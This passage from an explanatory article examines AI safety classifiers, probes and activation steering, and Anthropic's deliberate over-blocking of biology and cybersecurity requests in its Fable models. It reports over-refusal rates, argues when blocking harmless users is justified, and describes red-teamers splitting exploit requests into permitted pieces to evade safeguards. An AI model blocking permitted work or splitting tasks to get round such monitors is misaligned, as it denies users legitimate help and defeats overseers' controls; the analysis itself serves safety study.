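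Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether probes also react to sentence patterns. They trained probes on harmful and harmless prompts, then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something innocent while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. On the two datasets where GPT-4o then reworded the harmless prompts, the false positive rate fell to between 0% and 17%. The probes had apparently learned to associate a certain way of asking for instructions with danger. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process.

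These probes could score well without detecting harm, because each was trained on one set of harmful prompts and one set of ordinary instructions, and any difference between the sets would separate them. Better training data helps. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, where the same alarming words appear in safe and unsafe prompts. On types of prompt left out of training, the probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier, so they were using more than the words.

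But much of that advantage disappeared on OR-Bench, a collection of prompts by other authors. At their default threshold, the four probes caught 59% to 81% of its toxic prompts and flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that merely sound harmful. They flagged 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions, such as asking for tips on staying healthy. As with Google's probes for Gemini, a low false-positive rate on ordinary traffic is a very poor guide to how often a probe will wrongly flag a toxicologist or a crime novelist.

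Part of the problem may lie in the activations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) explains that when a model represents more concepts than its activations have entries, different combinations of concepts can produce the same activation. In the toy model with two entries, let (1, 0) stand for "computer code", (0, 1) for "passwords" and (0.6, 0.8) for "malware". A request about malware alone, at strength 5, gives 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), and so does a request with code at strength 3, passwords at strength 4 and no malware. No classifier given only this activation can distinguish the two requests, so it must either block the developer with the broken login service or let the malware request through. Exact matches should be rarer in activations with thousands of entries, but a partial overlap can still push a score over the threshold.

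### Shortcuts tied to a dataset

Developers usually assemble training data from several collections, many of which are entirely harmful or entirely harmless. A classifier can then do well by recognizing which collection a prompt came from. For instance, if the emails in the training data are all harmless or all attacks, the classifier can learn to give that same label to anything formatted as an email.

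Fomin, of the security company Zenity, measured how much this inflates test results. Fomin pooled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts included jailbreaks, requests for harmful content, hidden instructions in emails and tool outputs, and ordinary business and programming requests. The usual test holds back some prompts from every dataset, so the classifier has already trained on others like them. Fomin instead trained on all but one dataset, tested on that one, and repeated this for each dataset (after merging two very similar ones).

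For a dense probe on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 when whole datasets were held out of training. The AUC for the three other models in the main comparison fell by 0.08 to 0.165. Holding out data also raised false positives on emails from Enron, an energy company whose internal mail became public after its collapse. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of these emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. This is probably because several of the attack datasets hide their instructions in emails, so without Enron, most of the emails the probe saw in training were attacks.

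The table shows how often the classifiers flagged each harmless dataset after training on all the others, at a threshold of 0.5.

| Harmless dataset held out | Dense probe | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly (general questions) | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| OpenOrca (general instructions) | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| softAge (includes programming help) | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| 10k_prompts (includes business requests) | 7.6% | 10.9% |
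| Enron (business emails) | 17.4% | 14.3% |

SAE features were about as prone to these errors as raw activations. They did allow Fomin to look for the shortcuts individually, by checking how much of a feature's weight survives when a dataset leaves the training data:

*r*ⱼ = minᵢ (*w*ⱼ without dataset *i* / *w*ⱼ with all datasets)

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier and 0.06 when a particular dataset is left out, *r* is 0.03, and nearly all of the feature's apparent value came from that dataset. Fomin counted any feature with *r* below 0.5 as a shortcut and found that 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama, and 44% on Gemma. The cutoff is arbitrary, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the share on Llama from 14% to 56%.

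Removing the shortcuts is harder than finding them. When Fomin deleted the 14 shortcut features on Llama, the AUC changed by only 0.001 because other features carried much of the same information, so the study doesn't prove that those 14 features caused the errors. Seven standard remedies, such as rebalancing the training data, did not close the gap either. The directions that identify a dataset partly overlap with those that identify an attack, so removing the first also damages the second.

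### Unfamiliar traffic and updated models

On unfamiliar data, a detector can wrongly flag more harmless prompts or miss more harmful ones. Wang and colleagues' probes wrongly flagged 5% to 21% of the harmless prompts in a dataset they hadn't been trained on, but missed most of the attacks in two others. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench because those received lower scores. A threshold's error rates on one collection of prompts are thus a poor guide to its error rates on another, including customers' requests.

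A probe's false-positive rate can change when the model is updated, as well as when the requests change. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying model without changing the probe. In 10 of 18 comparisons the false-positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by at least half. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

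Monitoring AUC would have given almost no warning, because it changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and 1% of them are above the threshold. If an update raises the scores of all prompts, harmful and harmless, by 1.3 standard deviations, AUC stays the same, but about 15% of harmless prompts are now above the threshold.

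Shire and Kim corrected this error without any new labels. They scored a stored set of harmless prompts with the new model and moved the threshold until the classifier again flagged 1% of them, the target false-positive rate. The stored prompts have to resemble what customers send, though, or the rate will be right only for the stored set.

Labeled examples from real use help with unfamiliar requests too. McKenzie and colleagues' best probes had a mean AUC of about 0.91 on six datasets unlike their training data. Adding 32 labeled examples from the target dataset raised it to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97. That is little labeling for a large provider, but a person or another model has to read customers' conversations to do it.

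### Does a feature's label explain a block?

The best evidence that features help explain what a detector is doing comes from debugging. While preparing to test harmful-intent detectors, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training the final probes, and they doubt they would have noticed the question marks with dense probes alone. A dense probe could have used the same shortcut, and no one could have seen that by looking at its thousands of unnamed weights.

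Kantamneni and colleagues made a similar discovery in a dataset for telling AI-written text from human writing. A feature that responded mainly to periods had an AUC of 0.82, because the AI-written samples more often ended in a period and the human ones in a space. They also found this shortcut without an autoencoder, by running a dense probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing that it scored punctuation highest. Features are more convenient, because tools for labeling them already exist and they split a decision into several parts. *Position* (2025) replies to the negative results by arguing that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts, including spurious correlations, than to acting on known ones.

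Explaining a single block to the person affected is harder, partly because the feature's label may be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatically generated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An Italian cook blocked by that feature would be confused to see that label given as the reason.

A label can also fit the examples it was based on but be too broad. Another feature, labeled as detecting mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences. On the same sentences in French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not respond at all to the French phrase for "living room". A safety feature that behaved like this could block a permitted question in one language and allow it in another, even though its label would suggest that it treats both the same.

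Even an accurate label leaves the decision unexplained. Suppose a nursing student asks for a step-by-step account of how measles spreads through a hospital. A classifier on three features computes the following:

| Feature | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pathogen" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "step-by-step instructions" | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| "classroom exercise" | 2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

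With an offset of −2.5, the total is 0.5, and the system blocks anything above 0. "Pathogen" contributes most, so a short explanation would name it. But every permitted question about infectious disease would activate that feature, and most would get an answer. This one would also have been answered without the "step-by-step instructions" feature. The student also can't tell from the label whether the request broke a rule. Anthropic's researchers made a related point in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online research journal, where they reported finding features for dangerous content, including bioweapons, in Claude 3 Sonnet and warned against reading too much into the mere existence of such features.

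The list of contributions is still useful because it adds up exactly to the classifier's score, and an engineer could see from it that the phrase "step-by-step" had decided the result. Fomin tried to improve such lists by multiplying each contribution by *r*, which ranks shortcuts lower. This changed the 20 highest-ranked features for 98% of 1,000 prompts. Nobody has yet tested whether people find the new rankings more helpful, and Fomin describes individual explanations as indicative, not exhaustive.

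The list is less reliable when a dense probe makes the decision and an autoencoder only supplies the explanation afterwards. If *ĥ* is the autoencoder's approximate copy of the activation *h*, the probe's reading splits into two parts:

*w·h* = *w·ĥ* + *w·*(*h* − *ĥ*)

The labeled features account for only the first part. Smith and colleagues found that probes do worse on the copy than on the original, which suggests that the second part can matter. If Anthropic added feature labels to Fable 5's cyber safeguard, the labels wouldn't cover the second part or the language-model classifier that also contributes to the final decision.

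## Steering vectors as capability limits and the harm they do to permitted work

Probes and sparse-autoencoder (SAE) classifiers only read a model's activations, while steering changes them. A provider can use steering to make the model worse at a chosen subject, so that the user gets a vague or wrong answer rather than a refusal. Steering can also make the model worse at things the provider did not mean to restrict.

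### How steering limits an ability

An engineer first needs a direction for the subject, such as a difference of means:

*v* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*h*ᵢ⁺ − *h*ᵢ⁻)

*h*ᵢ⁺ is the activation on an example of the subject, and *h*ᵢ⁻ is the activation on a matching example without it. If the toy model's activations average (3.6, 4.8) on malware examples and (3, 4) on matching harmless ones, *v* is (0.6, 0.8). An SAE feature's direction can also serve as *v*, and it requires no matching examples.

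The engineer then chooses a layer and a strength. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) searched every layer of four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for the best place to steer seven behaviors, including refusal and flattery. The best layers were about 35% to 52% of the way through three of the models but 63% to 70% of the way through the fourth, so a setting that works on one model may not work on another. The strength must be high enough to have an effect without making the text incoherent.

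There are three common ways to change the activation:

- **Adding**: the engineer adds α*v*, which moves every activation by the same amount.
- **Removing**: the engineer subtracts the activation's whole reading along a direction *d* of length 1, so *h′* = *h* − (*d·h*)*d*.
- **Clamping**: the engineer sets the strength of an SAE feature to a fixed value *c*, whatever it was before.

If the engineer also keeps the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, clamping feature *i* amounts to

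*h′* = *h* + (*c* − *z*ᵢ)*d*ᵢ

where *z*ᵢ is the feature's strength and *d*ᵢ is its decoder direction. Clamping is therefore steering with a strength that adjusts to each token. A feature with strength 5 moves by −5 if the engineer clamps it to 0, and by −25 if the engineer clamps it to −20.

Removing the malware direction can also remove information needed for permitted work. In the toy model, the developer's request about the broken login service has activation (3, 4), which gives a malware reading of 5. Subtracting the malware component leaves (3, 4) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0, 0), so the model loses both the code and the passwords, which were all the request contained. In a real model, a permitted request usually overlaps only partly with the malware direction, so the model loses only part of this information.

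### Always-on and conditional steering

Always-on steering changes the model's activations on every request. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) show in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* that this is impractical for refusals. When they added a refusal vector to a small Qwen model, it refused even a harmless request to name two countries that use the euro.

Their alternative, conditional activation steering (CAST), steers only after a detector fires:

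*h′* = *h* + *f* · α*v*, where *f* = 1 if |cos(*h*, *c*)| > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here *c* is a direction for the subject that should trigger steering, θ is a threshold, and cos(*h*, *c*) measures how closely the direction of the activation *h* matches *c*. (At some layers, it works better to trigger steering when the cosine is below θ.) With *c* = (0.6, 0.8) and θ = 0.8, the activation (3, 4) has a cosine of 1 and triggers steering, while (5, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 and does not. Once triggered, CAST keeps adding the vector for the rest of the answer, so one false positive can affect everything the model writes afterwards.

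Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. On Hermes 2 Pro, an open model, CAST raised refusals of harmful prompts from 19.3% to 83.3%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. But the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, which detectors rarely flag by mistake, so these results provide little evidence of how often CAST would refuse questions from a security engineer or toxicologist.

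Later methods are designed to intervene more gently. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) describes a method that steers more strongly when it detects more undesired content, and reports less toxic text and better performance than CAST. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, point out that conditional methods still add the full vector to every entry of the activation once triggered. GAPS instead changes only the entries that carry information about the unwanted concept.

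### Two kinds of error

Conditional steering produces a false positive when its detector fires on permitted work. Steering can also damage abilities unrelated to the restricted subject, which researchers call collateral damage.

Blocking a request doesn't affect other work, because it leaves the model unchanged. Falling back to another model lowers performance, but the user gets an unmodified model with published benchmark scores. A steered model is effectively a new model, and its abilities are unknown until someone tests it with the steering on.

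The average harm to permitted work depends on both errors:

average loss = share of permitted requests steered × average loss on those requests

Suppose a conditional system steers 2% of permitted requests and lowers accuracy on them by 10 percentage points. The average loss across all permitted requests is only 0.2 points, which would be hard to detect on a benchmark, but the affected users still lose the full 10. If the provider doubled the steering strength and the loss grew to 50 points, the false-positive rate would still be 2%. Always-on steering would reduce accuracy for every user.

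Steering can also harm permitted work after a correct detection. If a user asks one forbidden question and then asks for help with a spreadsheet, steering that stays on may make that help worse. A false-positive rate based on the triggering request would not include this harm.

### Refusal features in Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) measured the benefits and side effects of always-on steering. The goal was to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests more often. The method strengthened refusal instead of suppressing knowledge, but it used the same clamping procedure.

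They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on the activations after the model's sixth layer. To find features involved in refusal, they recorded which ones were active while the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. They clamped the 52 candidates one at a time to a value of 12 and tested the model on 250 prompts. For the main experiments they chose the feature that increased refusals of harmful prompts the most.

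The table includes two sets of harmless prompts, from WildGuard and XSTest. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and guessing scores 25%. TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, and GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems.

| | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
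| Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The steered model scored lower on benchmarks because it got more questions wrong; the researchers found no refusals in its answers. On MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other. Accuracy fell in every main category, including math, where the questions give no reason to refuse.

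The autoencoder itself didn't cause the loss of accuracy either. When O'Brien and colleagues passed activations through it without clamping any features, MMLU accuracy fell by only 2.3 points and GSM8K accuracy rose by 3.2. The loss also wasn't specific to refusal, since amplifying a feature for Western philosophy could lower accuracy even more than amplifying the refusal feature. In one answer, the model credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

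The researchers found the same trade-off in Llama 3.1 8B. Clamping one feature to 2.5 raised the refusal rate on WildGuard's harmful prompts from 59.8% to 80.0%, but lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 59.1% and GSM8K accuracy from 78.9% to 60.7%.

When the researchers clamped another Llama feature to 3, the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, fell from 78.9% to 6.8%. False-refusal tests can miss this kind of damage. Refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts fell slightly, from 8.0% to 6.8%, which looks like an improvement. Refusals of WildGuard's harmless prompts rose from 3.1% to 12.7%, which shows more false refusals but not the loss of math ability.

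Weaker steering did much less damage. Clamping two features in Phi-3 Mini to 4 cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that appends optimized nonsense to a prompt, from 53.8% to 13.0%. MMLU accuracy fell by 3 points and GSM8K accuracy rose by 2. Attacks that built up to a harmful request over several turns required stronger steering, and an instruction in the system prompt worked slightly better. Clamping to 12 reduced the average success rate of these attacks from 55.9% to 32.6%, while the instruction reduced it to 29.4% and lowered MMLU accuracy by less than a point. But the instruction also made the model refuse over half of XSTest's harmless prompts.

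### Suppressing hazardous knowledge

Other researchers have used SAE features to remove dangerous knowledge, which is closer to what a provider would want from a capability limit. They usually measure success on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking, on which guessing would score 25%.

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) began with a single biology feature in a small Gemma model. Clamping it to 0 had no noticeable effect on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Clamping it to around −20 made the model choose a wrong answer with over 99% probability. The model's accuracy on unrelated questions did not fall until the clamp value went below −30.

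To remove more of the knowledge, the researchers had to clamp 10 to 20 features at once. This harmed the model's answers to unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did. RMU is an older method that retrains the model's weights to scramble its activations on hazardous text. But clamping did less harm than RMU to the model's ability to predict ordinary web text.

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, used biology features only as a trigger. When one exceeded a threshold, the system clamped a separate feature associated with refusal. Accuracy fell from 58.6% to 27.2% on hazardous biology and from 57.1% to 53.5% on unrelated questions. RMU reduced accuracy on hazardous biology to 31.5% and did not reduce it on unrelated questions.

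Khoriaty and colleagues combined the two results into one score:

alignment = *R*_good × (1 − *R*_bad)

*R*_good is the share of above-chance accuracy that the model keeps on safe questions, and *R*_bad is the share it keeps on hazardous ones. The paper's method scored 0.82 and RMU scored 0.81, even though the paper's method did more harm to unrelated knowledge. Its extra forgetting of hazardous knowledge offset that harm in the combined score, but that forgetting doesn't help a user with a permitted question.

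*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) has the strongest results. Its system calculates the share of a request's tokens that activate at least one of a chosen set of features. If the share is above a threshold, the system clamps all the chosen features on every token. With a 30% threshold, for example, the system would clamp the features on all 10 tokens of a request if 4 of them activated a chosen feature, but would leave the request alone if only 2 did.

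The researchers tested only questions that the original model had answered correctly in every ordering of the options. Accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 100% to 29.6%, compared with 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for Farrell and colleagues' method. Accuracy on unrelated questions was 99.3%.

That 99.3% mostly reflects how rarely the detector fired on unrelated questions. When Muhamed and colleagues clamped the features without first classifying the whole request, strong clamping lowered accuracy on unrelated questions. The detector limits how many requests are affected, but doesn't reduce the damage to a permitted request that triggers it. The researchers set the detector's threshold so that about 5% of their sample of Wikipedia text would exceed it.

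The sets of unrelated questions also left out the permitted subject most likely to suffer. For the biology experiments, both Farrell's and Muhamed's teams used questions on history, geography, computer science and human aging, but none on ordinary biology. For hacking, Muhamed's team replaced computer science with biology. In the biology experiment, accuracy fell to 97.6% on human aging, the subject closest to biology, and stayed at 100% on the other three. That drop is only a few questions, but the experiment didn't test the effect on the rest of biology.

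Such students could be affected, because the feature in Farrell and colleagues' first experiment responds to text about evolution, natural selection and mutation, which school biology courses cover. Muhamed and colleagues also chose features just by searching their labels for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity", and some of the resulting systems still outperformed RMU. Such a system may be suppressing the whole subject.

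But the method can separate closely related material when it has examples of both. In another test, Muhamed and colleagues had a model forget some BBC news articles and keep others. Its score fell from 29.5 to 0.4 on questions about the articles it was meant to forget, but only from 26.8 to 25.7 on questions about the rest. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports a similarly small loss of general ability from suppressing hacking knowledge. Accuracy on WMDP's hacking questions fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to guessing, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%.

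A low multiple-choice score may mean that the model has broken down rather than lost the knowledge. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing one token at a time. Suppressing selected features lowered accuracy on hacking questions to 26.8%, but the model also gave empty responses to 91 of 100 hacking prompts.

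Larger autoencoders may make suppression more precise. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, had models forget invented authors and compared the increase in prediction error on those authors with the increase on authors the models were supposed to remember:

selectivity = increase in error on forgotten authors / increase in error on retained authors

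In Llama 3.2 1B, selectivity rose from 3.1 with about 4,000 features to 6.1 with about 64,000. In the much smaller GPT-2 Small, it fell slightly, from 2.3 to 2.0. Even a selectivity of 6.1 means about one unit of unwanted damage for every six units of intended forgetting. Knowledge about invented authors is also easier to isolate than knowledge of hacking, most of which is shared with ordinary programming.

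### Putting a limit on collateral damage

An engineer can decide in advance how much damage is acceptable. Raj did this with three benchmarks: MMLU, a science test and a test of common sense. A steering strength was allowed only if

min over benchmarks of *L*(change in accuracy) ≥ −ε

Here *L* is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, and ε is the permitted loss. If ε is 3 points and the interval for one benchmark runs from −4 to +1, the setting fails, even though the best estimate is a loss of 1.5 points. Raj then froze the chosen settings and tested them on new questions.

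With a permitted loss of 1 point, 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behavior and direction had no usable setting. Of the other 24, only 9 still changed the behavior and stayed within the limit on new questions. With a permitted loss of 3 points, 40 of 55 did both. Raj notes that some failures at the 1-point limit may be due to small samples.

The settings chosen under the 3-point limit lowered accuracy by an average of 10.2 points on GSM8K, which was not one of the three protected benchmarks. Raj used only 64 math questions, and just 14 of the 56 individual drops were statistically clear. Still, it would be risky for a provider to assume that because steering leaves MMLU scores intact, it won't harm a customer's accounting or code.

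Damage can vary even among everyday requests. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), suppressing pairs of features mostly left recipes and tire-changing instructions readable, but every pair ruined an explanation of how an engine works. An automatic check for degenerate text did not flag some outputs in which the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal.

The damage from steering is hard to predict. In the toy model, steering harms code because the directions for code and malware overlap, but overlap explains only part of the damage in real models. Raj found a correlation of just 0.29 between the similarity of two directions and the effect of steering one behavior on the other. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) cites evidence that making steering directions perpendicular does not eliminate interference, and notes that researchers have mostly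 measured side effects only after steering.

Some recent steering methods are designed to limit this damage. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) presents a method that looks for the least disruptive change that still moves the activation far enough in the chosen direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes methods that change a token's activation only when it falls on the wrong side of a boundary. According to the paper, these methods could in principle stay on all the time without reducing capability. That seems plausible for traits such as honesty, where most ordinary text needs no correction. It seems less plausible for hacking, because a programmer's permitted questions may also fall on the wrong side of the boundary.

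### Anthropic's run-time modification

The only confirmed case on a major commercial model is the first version of Fable 5's safeguard against helping to build rival models, and that version may or may not have used steering vectors.

According to Anthropic's system card, early prototypes of the safeguard caused "repeated reasoning failures" in deployed copies of Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5. Anthropic compares the failures to "answer thrashing", a pattern it documented in an earlier model. It reports them in the card's assessment of model welfare because they came with apparent distress. Anthropic then tracked signs of distress in the model's behavior and with internal probes, and found that the model showed no more distress with the launched version of the safeguard than without it.

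So run-time modification can disrupt reasoning in a frontier model as well as in the small open models that most researchers study. But Anthropic does not specify whether the failures occurred on permitted work or on the requests it wanted to limit, where some loss of ability was the goal. The distress measurements don't show which, because a model can give a wrong answer without any sign of distress.

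Anthropic wrote in the original system card, in the passage that Willison preserved, that the interventions would not affect "the vast majority of coding work". This describes how often the safeguard would act but leaves out how much worse it would make the answers. Anthropic does not appear to have published the launched version's accuracy on permitted work with the modification active, or the false-positive rate of the detector that triggered it. The card's benchmark scores for Fable 5 reflect its production safeguards, but a modification that acts on very few requests would barely change an average score. Anthropic replaced the modification within 48 hours, so outside researchers had almost no time to measure its effects.

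## Deliberate over-blocking and where providers draw the line

Providers restrict some harmless requests because of misleading vocabulary or poor training data, but Anthropic also blocks many on purpose. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose to block almost all biology questions, knowing this would frustrate people with legitimate ones.

### Four bands of requests

Anthropic divides biology requests into four bands by how likely they are to be harmful, and divides cybersecurity requests similarly. In the table, the safety-margin examples are invented and the others follow Anthropic's descriptions.

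| Band | Biology | Cybersecurity | Does Fable block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly benign | Interpreting a lab result | Patching a known bug | No |
| Safety margin | Explaining how viruses enter cells | Explaining how a famous break-in worked | Yes, as a precaution |
| Dual-use | Virology or toxicology research | Penetration testing | Yes, by policy |
| Clearly harmful | Developing a biological weapon | Building a chain of exploits to attack someone | Yes, by policy |

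The dual-use band exists because the same work can be used to help people or to harm them. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a blood pressure drug, researchers isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. A classifier often can't determine the user's purpose from the conversation alone.

Anthropic further divides dual-use security work by risk. IT Brief New Zealand lists scanning public systems and finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find as lower-risk examples. Many of the actions Anthropic does block are routine in professional security testing, and the company says it is restricting them until it can better limit them to trusted users.

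Suppose Fable blocks a virologist's question about which mutations let a virus infect a new species. The block is a policy decision, because Anthropic treats virology as dual-use, and a more accurate classifier would block the question too. The virologist would have to either join a trusted access program or persuade Anthropic to change the policy.

If the virologist asked for a first-year lecture on how viruses enter cells, the block probably comes from the safety margin. Anthropic could fix it by accepting slightly more risk, or by training a classifier that separates lectures from research well enough to need less margin. But if the virologist asked to turn the laboratory's holiday schedule into a spreadsheet, and the file was full of pathogen names, the classifier has made a mistake. Adding more examples of harmless office work to its training data should help.

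It can be hard to tell a block caused by a deliberate safety margin from a mistake, because a provider can create a margin by lowering the classifier's threshold, without listing topics to block. Suppose a provider would normally set the threshold at 0.5 but lowers it to 0.1 for extra caution. A lecture request that scores 0.3 is now blocked because of the margin. The provider knew it would block requests like this, although nobody singled this one out. A holiday schedule that scores 0.8 would be blocked at either threshold, so that block is a mistake.

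Anthropic has not used "false positive" consistently. In June and August, it counted harmless requests blocked in the margin as false positives. In the September system card for Fable 5.1, it defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block" and separately mentions benign uses that it blocks out of caution. If blocks in the margin count as intended, they are excluded from the false-positive rate, and a company could lower that rate without answering any more requests.

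### When it makes sense to block a harmless request

Whether to block a request that is probably harmless depends on what each kind of error would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the request is part of an attempt to do harm, *H* the expected cost of helping such an attempt, and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless user. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, a provider should block when

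*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

which is the same as

*p* > *B* / (*H* + *B*)

Suppose a wrongful block costs the user $10 in lost time. If *H*, the cost of allowing a harmful request, is $990, the provider should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If *H* is $10 million, the threshold falls to about one in a million. Nearly all requests just above that threshold are harmless, but blocking them all still costs less than allowing them.

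*H* is the product of two uncertain numbers, the damage from an attack and the amount by which the model's answer raises the attack's chance of success. For an engineered outbreak that would cost $10 trillion, *H* is $1 billion if the answer raises that chance by one in 10,000, but $1 million if it raises it by one in 10 million. The table shows the expected harm, *p* × *H*, at each value of *H*, using invented values of *p*.

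| Request | *p* | *H* = $1 million | *H* = $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting a lab result | 1 in 10 billion | $0.0001: allow | $0.10: allow |
| Explaining how viruses enter cells | 1 in a million | $1: allow | $1,000: block |
| Growing a pathogen for a vaccine | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000: block | $1 million: block |

The safety margin concerns the lecture on viruses, and whether to block that lecture depends entirely on *H*. People will consider the block absurd if they think the model adds very little to an attacker's chances, and obviously right if they think it adds a thousand times that much.

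Fallback changes the calculation because a blocked user still gets an answer from a weaker model. *B* becomes the difference in value between the two models' answers, and *H* becomes the extra help an attacker would get from the stronger model. If the weaker model would help an attacker just as much, *H* is zero and there is no reason to block.

The rule also treats *p* as fixed, but attackers can adapt. Once they learn that a provider allows lectures and blocks research, they can disguise research as a lecture, and *p* rises for lectures. Anthropic gives this as a reason for having a margin. Many jailbreaks shift the boundary only slightly, so an attacker who gets past the classifier may only get answers to the harmless requests in the margin.

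Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for published vulnerabilities. It never got a working end-to-end exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 partial successes. In 10 of these, according to Anthropic, the testers had split the task into defensive or educational requests that the policy allows. A wider safety margin might have stopped some of these requests, but it would also have blocked more people who ask such questions for ordinary reasons.

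### A harm estimate that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic has published its conclusion about biological risk and some of the evidence, but not a value for *H*. It says its assessments show that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning abilities they could not get elsewhere. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that Fable 5.1 could help someone with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

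The system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, adds results from exercises with expert teams, several of which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In an exercise involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the card describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" by the model.

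These results suggest that the model saves experts a lot of time. They don't show how much it raises the chance that an attack succeeds, or how many people are trying. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the higher danger threshold, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what score would have crossed it. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is redacted, which is partly reasonable, since details of how a model helps weapon makers could be useful to them. But the redactions leave outsiders unable to work out whether *H* is closer to $1 million or $1 billion.

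*B* is somewhat easier to study from outside. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) points to a footnote in Anthropic's benchmark results for Fable 5.1. On Terminal-Bench, the model scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights, because the cyber safeguards triggered on tasks unrelated to hacking.

Google's researchers have been more open about how they weigh the errors, at least in their experiments. With the weights that Kramár and colleagues gave to each kind of error (5, 2 and 50), a detector minimizes the total error by blocking a given type of prompt when

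5*a* > 2*s* + 50*o*

Here *a*, *s* and *o* are the shares of attacks, harmless security prompts and ordinary prompts that are of this type. Suppose a type of question makes up 1% of attacks, 2% of harmless security prompts and no ordinary prompts. The left-hand side is then 5 and the right-hand side is 4, so the detector should block it, even though it is twice as common among harmless security prompts as among attacks. If it also made up 0.1% of ordinary prompts, the right-hand side would rise to 9 and the detector should allow it.

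Google's weights also build in deliberate over-blocking, which burdens people who work in security. Here, though, anyone can read the weights and object to them. It isn't clear whether Gemini's production probes use the same weights.

### How Anthropic moved the line

Anthropic changed Fable's classifiers four times in the five months after launch. Some changes altered what the policy allows and others made the classifiers apply it more accurately, but the headline figures combine the effects of both.

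| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
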